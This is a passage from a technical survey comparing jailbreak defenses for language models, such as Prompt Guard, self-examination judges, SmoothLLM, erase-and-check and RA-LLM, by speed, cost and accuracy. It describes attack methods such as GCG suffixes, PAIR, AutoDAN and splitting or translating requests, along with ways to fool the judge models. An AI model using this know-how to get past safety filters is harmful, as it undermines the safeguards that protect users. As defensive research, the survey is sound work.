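A trained classifier can look for wording typical of jailbreaks, even in fluent prompts. One widely used example is Prompt Guard, an open model from Meta. The *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation describes it as a BERT-type model, which reads the whole prompt in one forward pass and outputs only a label, "benign" or "malicious", so it has no decoding stage.

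According to the model card, Meta trained *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* on harmless web text and user prompts, along with known jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in outside material. Meta also added synthetic injections and attacks from its tests of earlier versions. The classifier is designed to detect explicit attempts to override a model's instructions, whether or not the request is harmful. A plainly worded request for bomb-making instructions can therefore pass, and the main model has to refuse it.

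On Meta's private test set, with the threshold set to block 1% of harmless prompts, the 86-million-parameter version caught 97.5% of attacks and a 22-million-parameter version caught 88.7%. The first generation of Prompt Guard caught only 21.2%, although it was the same size and speed as the new 86-million-parameter version. Meta credits the improvement mainly to a modified training objective that penalizes overconfidence on harmless prompts.

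Wang and colleagues tested the first generation on a wider range of attacks. It missed none of 1,000 jailbreaks collected from the internet, 8% of the GCG prompts, and 42% of the prompts from AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm to produce readable prompts. It also missed 94% of the prompts from TAP, an extension of PAIR, and at least 94% of those that split a request into innocent-looking pieces, translate it into Bengali, or spread it over several turns. A classifier that learns the wording of known jailbreaks has difficulty detecting attacks that don't use that wording.

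Training examples also matter when classifiers take nearly the same time to run. Zizzo and colleagues trained a classifier from DeBERTa, a small text-reading model, and compared it with ProtectAI's classifier, which has the same architecture. Their classifier caught 96.3% of attacks from the sources it was trained on and 91.0% from new sources, while ProtectAI's caught 21.7% and 55.1%. The first comparison favors their classifier, but neither had a known advantage on the new sources. Their classifier's false positive rate rose from about 0.4% on the familiar sources to 2.9% on the new ones.

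None of these results shows how well a classifier detects prompts that attackers have optimized against it. Meta warns that such attackers may find ways around Prompt Guard.

### Measured times

*Semalith v1.4* (2026) describes another DeBERTa classifier and times it on a consumer GPU. The table lists its result with those from the studies above.

| Check | Hardware | Input | Time per prompt | Source |
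|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity | V100 | 100 random prompts | 77.7 ms | Zizzo and colleagues |
| GPT-2 trained as a classifier | V100 | 100 random prompts | 13.2 ms | Zizzo and colleagues |
| DeBERTa classifier | V100 | 100 random prompts | 18.9 ms | Zizzo and colleagues |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | A100 | 512 tokens | 92.4 ms | Meta |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | A100 | 512 tokens | 19.3 ms | Meta |
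| Semalith v1.4 | RTX 4090 | Up to 256 tokens | 11.6 ms | *Semalith v1.4* |

All of these checks would fit within a chatbot's target time for the first token, but a 92-millisecond check would use nearly half of a voice agent's 0.2-second target.

The times are weak evidence of which method is inherently faster. GPT-2 took almost six times as long to compute perplexity as to classify a prompt, although both tasks need one pass through the same network. Perplexity requires more computation in the output layer, but in a model of GPT-2's size this increases the total by less than 50%. Most of the difference probably comes from the surrounding code.

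The larger Prompt Guard and Semalith have the same basic architecture and 86 million parameters in their main layers, yet their times differ by a factor of eight. Semalith's title gives 184 million parameters because that count includes the table that converts tokens into numbers. Prompt Guard's input may have been twice as long or longer, but that alone cannot explain the gap. By the formula in the previous section, Prompt Guard needs about 88 billion operations to read 512 tokens, which an A100 can do in roughly a millisecond. With models this small, software overhead and number format can affect running time more than the amount of computation does.

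These classifiers can also run without a GPU. *GuardNet* (2026) combines several small neural networks and takes about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, roughly 400 times faster than language models used as judges on the same hardware. But two of those models were more accurate.

Long prompts require more computation. Prompt Guard reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and checking them in parallel. A 5,000-token document needs ten passes, and each could raise a false alarm. If each segment had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 10% of harmless documents that long would trigger the filter. *Semalith v1.4* instead cut prompts off after 256 tokens in its timing test, which keeps the time low but would leave any later attack unread.

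Some requests can also take much longer to check than the average. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, which takes 35.3 milliseconds, and then classifies it with LightGBM in another 2.3. With logistic regression, a simpler classifier, the two steps take 38 milliseconds. The median for the whole process is then 41 milliseconds, but the slowest 1% of requests take at least 326. If the main model starts only after the check finishes, those requests are delayed by about a third of a second or more.

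## Experiments on self-examination

The small classifiers in the previous section learn from examples of known attacks. Self-examination can work without such examples because it relies on a general language model's ability to recognize harmful content. Most of the checks that researchers have timed take about a second or less. Their accuracy varies far more, and the same check can catch nearly every attack with one model but miss most with another.

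### Asking about a finished answer

*LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) proposed the simplest version of self-examination. The model answers the prompt as usual. The software then puts the answer, without the user's prompt, into a fixed question asking whether the text contains harmful content. A second copy of the model, or a different model, replies "Yes, this is harmful" or "No, this is not harmful", and the user sees the answer only if the reply is no.

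The researchers tested self-examination on 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2-7B. They got the harmful answers by having Llama 2 continue a sentence that began "Sure, here is" and by giving GPT-3.5 requests framed as fiction or as serving a good purpose. They could not reproduce the GCG attack, so their results don't cover adversarial suffixes.

| Judge | Source of the answers | Accuracy, question first | Accuracy, question last | False positives, question first | False positives, question last |
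|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 98% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 77% | 94.6% | 42% | 9% |
| Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 81.8% | 80% | 38% |

When the question came last, each model detected 98% of its own harmful answers. The order mostly affected false alarms. When the question came first, Llama 2 flagged even the answer to "Steps to open a spreadsheet" as harmful.

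Putting the question last also lets the judge reuse the KV cache from the conversation. But that cache includes the user's prompt, which an attacker may have written, and Phute and colleagues gave their judge only the answer. These accuracy figures may therefore not apply to a judge that reuses the cache.

Phute and colleagues say their method is faster than earlier defenses, which preprocess the prompt or generate text repeatedly, but they give no timings. The claim is plausible for the repeated-generation defense they cite, which increased generation time by 300%, because their check adds only one short reply. It is doubtful for a perplexity filter, which generates no text. They also had to sort the replies by hand because Llama 2's replies sometimes didn't follow the required format.

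### Checking the prompt, the answer or both

A judge can read the prompt, the answer or both. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (Brown, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared the three arrangements with Vicuna-7B, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 as judges. The attacks used 100 harmful requests, each followed by a GCG suffix trained against the answering model. Without a judge, the attack succeeded 95% of the time against Vicuna-7B, 89% against Mistral-7B and 45% against Llama 2-7B. Every judge brought these rates close to zero in all three arrangements.

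The open judges did as well as GPT-4 or better in most cases, so a judge didn't have to be large. But because the answering models themselves had only about 7 billion parameters, the study doesn't show whether a judge can be much smaller than the model it protects.

Checking only the prompt takes the least compute, and checking both the prompt and the answer requires processing the most text. The researchers report only one time for all three arrangements, about 2 minutes for 100 checks. Generating 100 answers takes 20 minutes, so by that measure the check adds about 10% to the running time.

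The judges blocked GCG attacks partly by rejecting gibberish. No judge blocked more than 2% of 100 everyday instructions, such as how to brew coffee. When the researchers appended the row of exclamation marks that a GCG search starts from, Vicuna blocked 91% of the same instructions and Llama 2 blocked 11%. With a finished suffix, the three open judges blocked all of the instructions and GPT-4 blocked 68%. But unlike a perplexity filter, the judges also detected harmful requests that had no suffix.

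### Attacks on the judge

Brown and colleagues then attacked the main model and the judge together. If the judge reads the prompt, a single suffix can target both models. If the judge reads only the answer, the attacker can tell the main model to copy a second suffix that targets the judge onto the end of its answer. The table gives the success rate of the strongest attack in each arrangement, with the same model answering and judging.

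| Model | No judge | Judge reads prompt | Judge reads answer | Judge reads both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 95% | 59% | 67% | 49% |
| Llama 2-7B | 45% | 27% | 21% | 37% |

The judge still helped in every case, but much less than before. Reading both texts gave the best protection with Vicuna and the worst with Llama 2, so the extra tokens did not reliably make the defense more robust. GPT-4 was harder to fool, and let through at most 10% when it judged both texts for Vicuna. The researchers didn't try every attack in every arrangement, and they describe their attacks as baselines rather than the strongest possible.

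A judge is easier to defeat when the attacker doesn't also have to make the main model comply. *SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) aimed GCG at the judge alone, and the resulting suffixes got past the LLM Self Defense question 99% of the time.

### Running the check alongside the answer

Wang and colleagues' defense, SelfDefend, sends the prompt to two models at once. The main model begins to answer, but the software holds back the text while a second model, which can be a copy of the first, examines the prompt. If the second model writes "No", meaning it found no problem, the software releases the answer as the main model writes it. Otherwise the user gets a refusal that names the harmful part of the prompt.

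The researchers wrote two versions of the question. In the direct version, the second model must copy out any part of the prompt that violates its safety policies, so a harmless prompt takes a one-word reply. In the intent version, the model must summarize what the user wants in one sentence and then judge the summary.

With GPT-4 in both roles, the direct question cut the average success rate of ten attacks from 32% to 5%. With GPT-3.5, it cut the rate only from 65% to 60%, but the intent question cut it to 24%. The weaker model had to write more to judge well, which offsets some of the savings from using a cheaper model.

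The team also trained a dedicated second model from Llama 2-7B, using GPT-4's verdicts on about 39,000 prompts. When this model protected the chat version of Llama 2-7B, the average attack success rate fell from 58% to 12% with either question.

The extra delay was small, as the table shows.

| Second model | Average extra delay, harmless prompts | Extra delay, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.07 s with the intent question | Average 0.06 s, below 0.1 s for every attack |
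| GPT-4 | 0.03 s with the intent question | Average 0.35 s, up to 1.56 s |
| Trained Llama 2-7B | 0 to 0.01 s | Below 0.1 s for eight of ten attacks, up to 0.39 s |

More than 95% of harmless prompts had no extra delay, except with GPT-3.5 and the intent question, where the share was about 80%. Jailbreak prompts caused longer delays with GPT-4, probably because it often refuses them in a few words. The main model then finishes before the check does, so the user has to wait for the check.

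Averaged over the ten attacks and the harmless prompts, the trained model added 0.032 seconds with the direct question and 0.077 seconds with the intent question. Meta's Llama Guard, which is also built from Llama 2-7B, added 0.51 seconds. But the researchers ran Llama Guard before the answer was generated and their own model while it was being generated, so much of the gap comes from when the two models ran. Running Llama Guard during generation should hide most of its delay too.

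These figures do not include the computation. By a rough count, the direct question adds 70 tokens of instructions to the prompt, and the intent question, which includes two worked examples, adds 250. In the earlier example of a 200-token prompt and a 400-token answer, a second model as large as the first would increase the token count by about 45% with the direct question and almost 80% with the intent question. A trained second model also uses about 14 gigabytes of memory.

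The measured delays also leave out part of the user's wait. The extra delay is zero whenever the check finishes before the whole answer does, even though the user sees no text until the verdict. At the example's speeds, the direct question would hold back the text for about 0.05 seconds and the intent question, with some 20 tokens to write, for about 0.45 seconds, but the measured extra delay would be zero for both. A 0.45-second delay is acceptable for a chatbot but is more than twice a voice agent's target for the first token.

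The trained models were also harder to fool than the LLM Self Defense question. GCG suffixes aimed only at the judge succeeded 8% of the time against the direct version and 9% against the intent version. When the attacker put separate strings for the main model and the judge into one prompt, 32% of attacks got past both with the direct version and 4% with the intent version. The 4% figure may be too low, because the researchers attacked the intent version by searching for strings that would make the judge state the harmful goal and then answer "No". A search for strings that produce a harmless summary might have worked better.

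### Reading a verdict without writing one

*When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* (2026) found that taking a check's verdict from the model's internal activations, instead of having the model write it, cut the time roughly in half. The detector runs the prompt through the model up to a chosen layer and classifies the activations there. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this took 57 milliseconds, compared with 117 for a judge of the same size that could write up to eight tokens. With 32 billion parameters, the times were 103 and 192 milliseconds.

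*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that detects jailbreaks from the first few tokens of the main model's answer. One or two candidates for the first token usually have nearly all the probability when the prompt is ordinary, but the probability is spread over more candidates when the prompt is a jailbreak. The method takes the 50 highest probabilities at each of the first five positions in the answer, converts them to negative logarithms, and gives these 250 numbers to a support vector machine, a simple classifier that learns a boundary between two groups.

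The researchers count this as one pass through the model, but the model actually has to read the prompt and then take four decoding steps, because each position depends on the token before it. It would need those steps for its answer anyway, so this adds very little computation. The method can stop an attack after five tokens.

*SelfGrader* instead gives the model a separate prompt that asks for a harmfulness grade from 0 to 100. The model doesn't write the grade. The software looks at the scores for the number tokens at the first output position, converts them to probabilities, and averages the possible grades by weight. A second prompt asks in the same way how safe the request is, and the software combines the two:

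score = 0.5 × harm grade + 0.5 × (100 − safety grade)

The defense blocks requests that score above 50. A request with a harm grade of 80 and a safety grade of 30 scores 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × (100 − 30) = 75, so the user gets a refusal.

The second prompt doubles the amount of text the model reads, but removing it raised the false positive rate from 1.9% to 29.3%. Removing the graded examples from the prompts increased the share of attack prompts that passed the check from 2.5% to 70%.

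| Method and model | Access required | Time | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass detection, Llama 2-7B | All token probabilities | 0.23 s (A100) | 99.8% | Less than 0.1% |
| Single-pass detection, Vicuna-13B | All token probabilities | 0.36 s (A100) | 93.7% | 11.8% |
| Single-pass detection, GPT-4o-mini | Top five probabilities per token | Not reported | 91.2% | 13.3% |
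| SelfGrader, Llama-3-8B | Scores of the number tokens | 0.77 s (RTX A6000) | 97.5% | 1.9% |

The two methods were tested with different attacks, different harmless prompts and different hardware, so the table can't be used to rank them. SelfGrader also has to process two long sets of instructions, while single-pass detection adds nothing to the prompt.

These defenses need access to token probabilities, which limits where they can run. OpenAI's interface gave Candogan and colleagues only the five highest probabilities per token, so they used the first 25 positions instead of the first five, which delayed the verdict. SelfGrader needs token scores only from the grading model, so an operator can protect a closed model with a separate open one, but this requires memory for a second set of weights. When Llama-3-8B graded the prompts sent to it, the extra memory was only 640 megabytes.

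*SALLIE* (2026) describes a method that needs the model's internal activations, which it compares with stored examples after a single pass. The method took between 217 and 712 milliseconds for a 1,000-token prompt, depending on the model, so a check can be slow on long prompts even if it generates no text.

Single-pass detection also needs examples of attacks to train its classifier, which self-examination does not. With Vicuna, a version trained only on GCG caught 98% of GCG prompts, none from AutoDAN and 5% from PAIR. One trained on PAIR caught 84% of the prompts from PAP, another attack that uses a language model to write persuasive requests. The detector also blocked harmless requests of unfamiliar kinds. It blocked 68% of a set of coding prompts at first, and 9% after the researchers added 200 examples from each of two new harmless datasets to its training data. Retraining takes only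 seconds, but someone has to notice the new attack or task first.

Candogan and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the classifier by changing GCG so that it also kept the output probabilities close to those for harmless prompts. On Llama 2, this search never succeeded within 500 steps, while ordinary GCG usually succeeded in 20 to 300.

### When self-examination is cheap

Self-examination looks to add the smallest share of response time when answers are long. In the earlier example, a one-word answer check adds 1.8% to the response time for a 400-token answer but 25% for a 20-token one. Brown and colleagues' figure of 10% came from answers that took about 12 seconds each. SelfGrader took 0.77 seconds, almost as long as the 0.86 seconds the undefended model took to respond to the same attack prompts.

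The 10% figure also leaves out how long an answer check keeps the text from the user. That wait would be about 13 seconds based on Brown and colleagues' times, assuming the models handled one request at a time. SelfDefend avoids most of the wait by checking the prompt instead, but it cannot catch harm that appears only in the answer.

*TrajGuard* (2026) describes a way to check an answer while the model writes it. The method tracks the model's internal activations from token to token to detect a sustained drift toward those typical of harmful text. Most steps need little computation. The user doesn't have to wait for the full answer, but some harmful text may appear before the drift is clear, unless the software holds back the latest tokens.

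False positives can be a bigger drawback of self-examination than the time it takes. Candogan and colleagues tested the LLM Self Defense method with each model judging its own answers, on attacks that had already succeeded against the undefended model. Llama 2 caught more than 99% of these attacks but blocked 30.5% of the everyday instructions in AlpacaEval. Vicuna-13B blocked only 2.5% of the instructions but caught just 23% of GCG attacks and 6% of PAIR attacks. Despite these differences in accuracy, the method took 1.3 to 1.4 seconds with both models.

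The result for Vicuna also conflicts with that of Brown and colleagues, whose smaller Vicuna judge stopped nearly all GCG attacks when it read only the answers. They worded the question differently, instructing the model to act as a security officer and to reply only "safe" or "unsafe". The wording may matter as much as the size of the judge, and it adds only a few tokens.

When an answer check blocks a harmless request, it wastes the whole answer. If the check blocks a share f of harmless requests, the main model writes 1 / (1 − f) answers for each one a user receives. At a rate of 2%, the model writes 2% more answers. At Llama 2's rate of 30.5%, it writes 44% more, which is more than four times the 10% that the check itself added in Brown and colleagues' experiments.

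## Experiments on randomized perturbation and erasure

Self-examination adds one or two short calls to a request. Randomized perturbation and erasure add many calls, each on an altered version of the prompt. The amount of computation depends on the number of versions and what the model does with each. In one defense, the model generates a full answer to every version, while in others it generates ten tokens or only computes a label.

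### How SmoothLLM works

A suffix found by the GCG search usually stops working when a few of its characters change. SmoothLLM (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) is a defense based on that weakness. It makes N copies of the prompt, changes a random q% of the characters in each, and has the model answer all of them. A judge then labels each answer as a jailbreak or not. If more than half are jailbreaks, the user gets one of them. Otherwise the user gets one of the other answers, which for a harmful request is normally a refusal.

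Swaps replace characters at scattered positions, insertions add new characters, and patches overwrite one continuous stretch. These changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, because the software doesn't detect whether there is a suffix or where it begins.

To calculate how many copies are enough, Robey and colleagues assume that each suffix is k-unstable. This means that the attack fails if at least k characters of the suffix differ from the original, and works if fewer do. For a given q, the assumption determines α, the chance that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. The chance that the vote stops the attack is then a sum of binomial terms:

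chance of stopping the attack = Σ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With two copies and α = 0.8, the attack gets through only if both copies jailbreak the model, so the defense succeeds with probability 1 − 0.2² = 96%. With ten copies, the probability rises to 99.4%.

Three copies do worse than two, at 89.6%, because a tie counts as a success for the defense. With two copies, the jailbreak only has to fail on one, but with three there can be no tie, so it has to fail on two.

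The tie rule also affects harmless prompts. In the GCG experiments, the judge was a list of refusal phrases, so the vote was between answering and refusing. The last column below applies if the model refuses 20% of the altered copies of a harmless prompt, perhaps because it can't understand them.

| Copies | Attack stopped, α = 0.8 | Attack stopped, α = 0.4 | Harmless prompt refused |
|---|---|---|---|
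| 1 | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 96% | 64% | 36% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 35.2% | 10.4% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 36.7% | 3.3% |

More copies help in the long run only if most of them defeat the attack. At α = 0.4, which might describe a fluent jailbreak that still works with typos, ten copies stop the attack slightly less often than one.

Changing more characters raises α without any extra computation. The attack prompts for Llama 2 had an average of 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. Swapping 5% replaces eight characters, four or five of them in the suffix on average. A suffix that breaks after two changes then fails in about 99% of copies. One that breaks after five changes fails in only 51%, and ten copies stop it about two-thirds of the time. If the defense swaps 10% of the characters instead, that 51% rises to 99%. (These figures use the standard hypergeometric count. The formula for α printed in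 the paper miscounts the ways to choose positions within the suffix.)

### Measured times for SmoothLLM

With swaps, Robey and colleagues measured 3.66 seconds per prompt for two copies and 4.21 seconds for ten, using Vicuna-13B on an A100. Llama 2-7B on an A6000, a smaller GPU, took 3.30 and 4.36 seconds. Five times as many queries took only 15% more time with Vicuna and 32% more with Llama 2. Ten copies run one after another would have taken about five times as long as two, so the GPUs must have processed the copies in batches.

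The timing table doesn't include the undefended model, so these percentages compare two settings of the defense. Each extra copy added about 0.07 seconds on the A100 and 0.13 on the A6000. If the second copy added the same time, a single answer would take about 3.6 seconds on the A100 and 3.2 on the A6000, and running ten copies would add roughly 17% and 38%, respectively.

Checking answers against a list of refusal phrases takes almost no time, but a better judge may take noticeably longer. For PAIR attacks, the researchers used Llama Guard, which has to read every answer. In the earlier example of a 200-token prompt and a 400-token answer, ten copies add 5,400 tokens. A guard as large as the main model would process another 4,550 tokens to judge all ten answers.

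### Protection gained and accuracy lost

Robey and colleagues emphasize how much a single extra query can reduce the attack success rate. With two copies of the prompt and 10% of characters swapped, GCG's success rate fell from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2. With more than six copies, it fell below 1% on both. Some of the remaining successes may be judging errors. Models often replied to heavily altered prompts that the question was a series of unrelated words, and phrase-matching judges can count such replies as jailbreaks.

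The researchers also compared SmoothLLM with a perplexity filter on Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. SmoothLLM used ten copies of each prompt and changed 5% of the characters. It cut PAIR's average success rate from 53% to 21%, while the filter cut it to 36%. Both held GCG's success rate below 1%. An operator worried only about gibberish suffixes would therefore gain nothing by generating nine extra answers instead of running one pass through a scoring model.

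Ordinary answers get worse because the model is responding to an altered prompt. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense where guessing scores 50%, undefended Llama 2 scored 76.7%. With 5% of characters swapped, it scored 55.1% with two copies, 62.1% with ten and 64.3% with twenty. Using two copies needs only one extra query but lowered accuracy the most, and the 3.1% result against GCG came from swapping 10% of characters. Patches lowered accuracy less than swaps (to 70.3% with twenty copies) but gave weaker protection. With two copies and 10% of characters changed, patches left GCG's success rate on Vicuna at 39.8%.

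Robey and colleagues also tried a variant that uses the altered copies only for the vote and then answers the original prompt. It was about as robust as the standard version and matched the undefended model's accuracy on an instruction-following test. It needs only one more generated answer. But the printed rule returns the answer to the original prompt unless all the copies jailbreak the model. If an attack works on the original prompt but fails on the copies, this rule would return the harmful answer, so the description probably doesn't match the version they tested.

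### Does the attacker pay more?

Robey and colleagues argue that SmoothLLM takes far less computation than the GCG attack it defends against. GCG needs about 256,000 queries to find one suffix, whereas SmoothLLM usually needs no more than 20 per prompt. They put the difference at five to six orders of magnitude, but by their own counts it is a factor of 25,600 when SmoothLLM uses ten copies of the prompt, which is between four and five orders of magnitude. The GCG search takes about 90 minutes on an A100 and the defense takes 4.21 seconds, a factor of nearly 1,300.

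The comparison also leaves out how often each side has to run its queries. The attacker searches for a suffix once and can reuse it if it works on other requests, as the suffixes that Zou and colleagues optimized for many requests did. The operator has to run the defense on every request, including harmless ones. At nine extra queries per request, the defense has used more queries than the search after about 28,000 requests, which a popular service might receive in minutes. The argument also applies only to attacks that need many queries. PAIR's ten or so queries per jailbreak are no more than SmoothLLM uses to answer one prompt, and an attacker who copies a jailbreak from a website needs none.

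### Erase-and-check and its guarantee

The binomial formula for SmoothLLM gives a guarantee only if suffixes are k-unstable. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes erase-and-check, a method whose guarantee doesn't depend on how fragile the attack is. It uses a safety filter, which can be any model that labels a prompt harmful or safe. To defend against suffixes, the software runs the filter on the whole prompt, then removes up to d tokens one at a time from the end, running the filter again after each removal. If the filter labels any version harmful, the software blocks the prompt.

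If an attacker adds a six-token suffix to a harmful request, the filter checks the original request after six removals. The attack fails if the filter classifies that request as harmful, whatever the six tokens were. The same holds for every suffix of up to d tokens, so the guaranteed detection rate is at least the filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests. That rate was 92% for a filter made by prompting Llama 2, and 100% for DistilBERT, a small text classifier that the researchers trained for the task and tested on 120 requests.

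The guarantee covers only attacks that add tokens to the request. Attacks that rewrite the request, such as PAIR, can produce a prompt that doesn't contain the original, so removing tokens may never uncover it.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a suffix it is d + 1. If the attacker can insert one block anywhere in a prompt of n tokens, the software has to try removing every block of up to d tokens, so the number grows roughly as n × d. If the attacker can scatter d tokens through the prompt, it has to try every set of up to d tokens, and the number grows as nᵈ. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scattered its tokens this way. For a prompt of 50 tokens, the counts are:

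| Where tokens may be added | Tokens removed, at most | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| One block anywhere | 20 | 811 |
| Scattered | 2 | 1,276 |
| Scattered | 4 | 251,176 |
| Scattered | 6 | About 18.3 million |

For scattered tokens and d = 20, there are more than 100 trillion.

On an A100, the DistilBERT version took 0.28 seconds per harmless prompt to check for inserted blocks of up to 10 tokens, and 0.30 seconds for blocks of up to 20 or 30. The time stopped growing because the prompts averaged only about 14 tokens, which leaves about a hundred possible blocks, however large the maximum block length d is. If each check took as long as it did here, a 50-token prompt would take about 2.3 seconds with d = 20, and a 200-token prompt about 11.

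For scattered tokens, the same version took 0.32 seconds with up to two tokens removed, 4.59 with up to four and 28.11 with up to six. That is 3 to 4 milliseconds per check. At 3 milliseconds each, the 18.3 million checks for a 50-token prompt would take about 15 hours.

As a filter, DistilBERT was up to 20 times faster than Llama 2 for suffixes and up to 40 times faster for inserted blocks, so Llama 2 may have needed around 11 seconds per prompt for blocks of about ten tokens. The researchers stopped at 12 tokens with Llama 2 because it became much slower and much less accurate. Each extra version of a prompt that the filter checks is another chance for a false alarm, and one false alarm blocks the prompt. DistilBERT suffered less from this, probably because its training data included shortened versions of harmless prompts labeled as safe.

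### Faster versions without the guarantee

Kumar and colleagues also tested three methods that skip most of the checks. All three use the DistilBERT filter and lack the guarantee. The researchers attacked the filter with 20-token suffixes from a modified GCG search, which reduced its detection rate to zero when it checked only the complete prompt.

RandEC runs the filter on the prompt and on a random sample of the shortened versions. With up to 20 tokens removed, sampling 30% of the versions reduces the number of checks from 21 to seven. RandEC caught more than 90% of the attacks in less than 0.03 seconds per prompt.

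That rate is higher than the guarantee alone would predict. When a suffix has 20 tokens, only one of the 20 shortened versions is the original request, and a 30% sample includes it 30% of the time. In most of the other cases, the filter must have recognized the request with part of the suffix still attached. RandEC therefore seems to work mainly because suffixes stop working when incomplete, a weakness SmoothLLM also relies on. The search for suffixes targeted only the filter, so it doesn't show whether an attacker could find a suffix that still works when shortened.

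GreedyEC doesn't require the positions of the extra tokens. In each round, it tries removing every token in turn, keeps the removal that makes the filter rate the prompt most harmful, and stops if the filter labels the result harmful. Nine rounds on a 50-token prompt need at most 50 + 49 + … + 42 = 414 checks after the first one. GreedyEC caught over 94% of the attacks in less than 0.06 seconds and blocked fewer than 4% of harmless prompts.

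The third method, GradEC, uses the filter's gradients to choose which tokens to remove. It needed up to 100 rounds and 0.4 seconds to catch 76%, so it was slower and less accurate than the other two.

### Dropping tokens and reading the first words of the answer

The model can take the place of a separate filter, since its training already makes it refuse most plain harmful requests. *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* (Cao, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes RA-LLM, a method that relies on these refusals. If the model doesn't refuse the original prompt, the software makes up to 20 copies, drops a random 30% of the tokens from each, and has the model write at most ten tokens in reply, enough to show whether the reply begins with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". If about a fifth or more of the copies draw a refusal, the user gets a refusal too. Otherwise the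 user gets the answer to the original prompt, so the altered copies can't lower its quality.

On Vicuna-7B, RA-LLM reduced the success rate of GCG from 98.7% to 10.7% and that of popular handwritten jailbreaks from 98.7% to 12%. A perplexity filter had stopped none of the handwritten jailbreaks. Dropping tokens from a long role-play can remove the instructions that make it work, whereas a typo in those instructions may leave them readable. RA-LLM was less effective against AutoDAN's evolved prompts, 42% of which still succeeded on Vicuna. With the defense, Vicuna answered 98.7% of ordinary questions, down from 99.3%, and Guanaco answered 92%, down from 95.3%.

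Cao and colleagues report that the method added 3.93 seconds, or 18.7%, to Vicuna's average time of 20.97 seconds on an A6000. But they timed only attack prompts. The software stops after four refusals, which often happens early in an attack. It passes a prompt only after 17 copies have drawn no refusal, so a harmless prompt needs at least 17 of the 20 trials. All 20 took 9.26 seconds, or 44% of the normal time. Most users send harmless prompts and would wait an extra 8 to 9 seconds, about twice the reported figure.

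Stopping early saves computation, but it requires the software to run the trials one after another, or at least in groups. Each trial took nearly half a second, and a batch of 20 might take little longer than a single trial because each reply has only ten tokens. An operator with spare capacity could probably cut the delay to about a second by always running all 20 at once, but would lose the computation saved by stopping early.

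The defense's effect on price differs from its effect on time. For prompts averaging 23 tokens and answers averaging 275, the researchers calculate that 20 trials would add 125% to the bill at GPT-4's prices and 150% at GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Together, the trials use about 316 input tokens, compared with 23 for the original prompt, and generate only 200 output tokens. The price of the trials rises with the length of the prompt but does not depend on the length of the answer.

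On the same machine, a perplexity filter added 1.45 seconds and the LLM Self Defense question added 49 seconds, more than 30 times what Candogan and colleagues measured for the same method with other models. Vicuna often departed from the yes-or-no format and continued writing, so limiting the reply length would probably have removed most of the delay.

The paper also proves that RA-LLM must reject an attack under certain conditions, but the proof covers almost nothing at the default settings. It requires

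r > t + c

where r is the share of altered copies that the model refuses when blank tokens replace the adversarial ones, t is the refusal threshold of 0.2, and c is the chance that at least one adversarial token survives the random dropping. Since r can't exceed 1, c has to be below 0.8. One adversarial token survives with probability 0.7, so the condition can hold. At least one of two survives about 91% of the time, so it can't. A GCG suffix typically has 20 tokens. The evidence for RA-LLM is therefore the experiments, including some with attackers who knew about the defense. Attacking the defended model directly with AutoDAN and TAP produced no successful jailbreaks, but the researchers suggest that the fixed refusal message gave these searches nothing to improve on.

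### Rewriting the prompt

Changing characters or dropping tokens makes a prompt harder to understand. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) kept SmoothLLM's vote but replaced the random changes with rewriting. The model rewrites each copy of the prompt, for example by correcting the spelling, paraphrasing the text or summarizing it, and then answers the rewritten version. Ten copies therefore need 20 calls that generate text, plus one judgment per answer.

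Each kind of rewriting suits different prompts. Correcting the spelling removes much of a GCG suffix and hardly changes a harmless request. A summary can remove the invented story from a PAIR prompt, but it also loses details from ordinary requests. The strongest version uses a small trained network to choose the rewriting for each prompt, which takes very little computation compared with the 20 calls.

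The table gives results for Vicuna-13B, using attacks that had already succeeded against the undefended model. The last two columns measure ordinary performance by how often the model met precise requirements such as "all lower case" and how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of an older model.

| Defense | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | AutoDAN succeeds | Requirements met | Answers preferred |
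|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% | 86.9% |
| SmoothLLM, 10% swapped | 0% | 46% | 56% | 18.7% | 58.7% |
| Erase-and-check, suffixes | 0% | 10% | 2% | 22.9% | 62.8% |
| One paraphrase, no vote | 20% | 36% | 50% | 29.8% | 72.2% |
| Ten paraphrases | 12% | 40% | 52% | 40.7% | 76.0% |
| Ten copies, rewriting chosen for each prompt | 2% | 20% | 26% | 44.2% | 84.4% |

The gain over character changes is largest on ordinary prompts, where the version that chooses how to rewrite the prompt comes close to the undefended model. Training may explain part of this, since the network was trained on other GCG and PAIR attacks and on the same set of precise requirements. But it was not trained on AutoDAN or on the prompts in the last column, and it did well on both.

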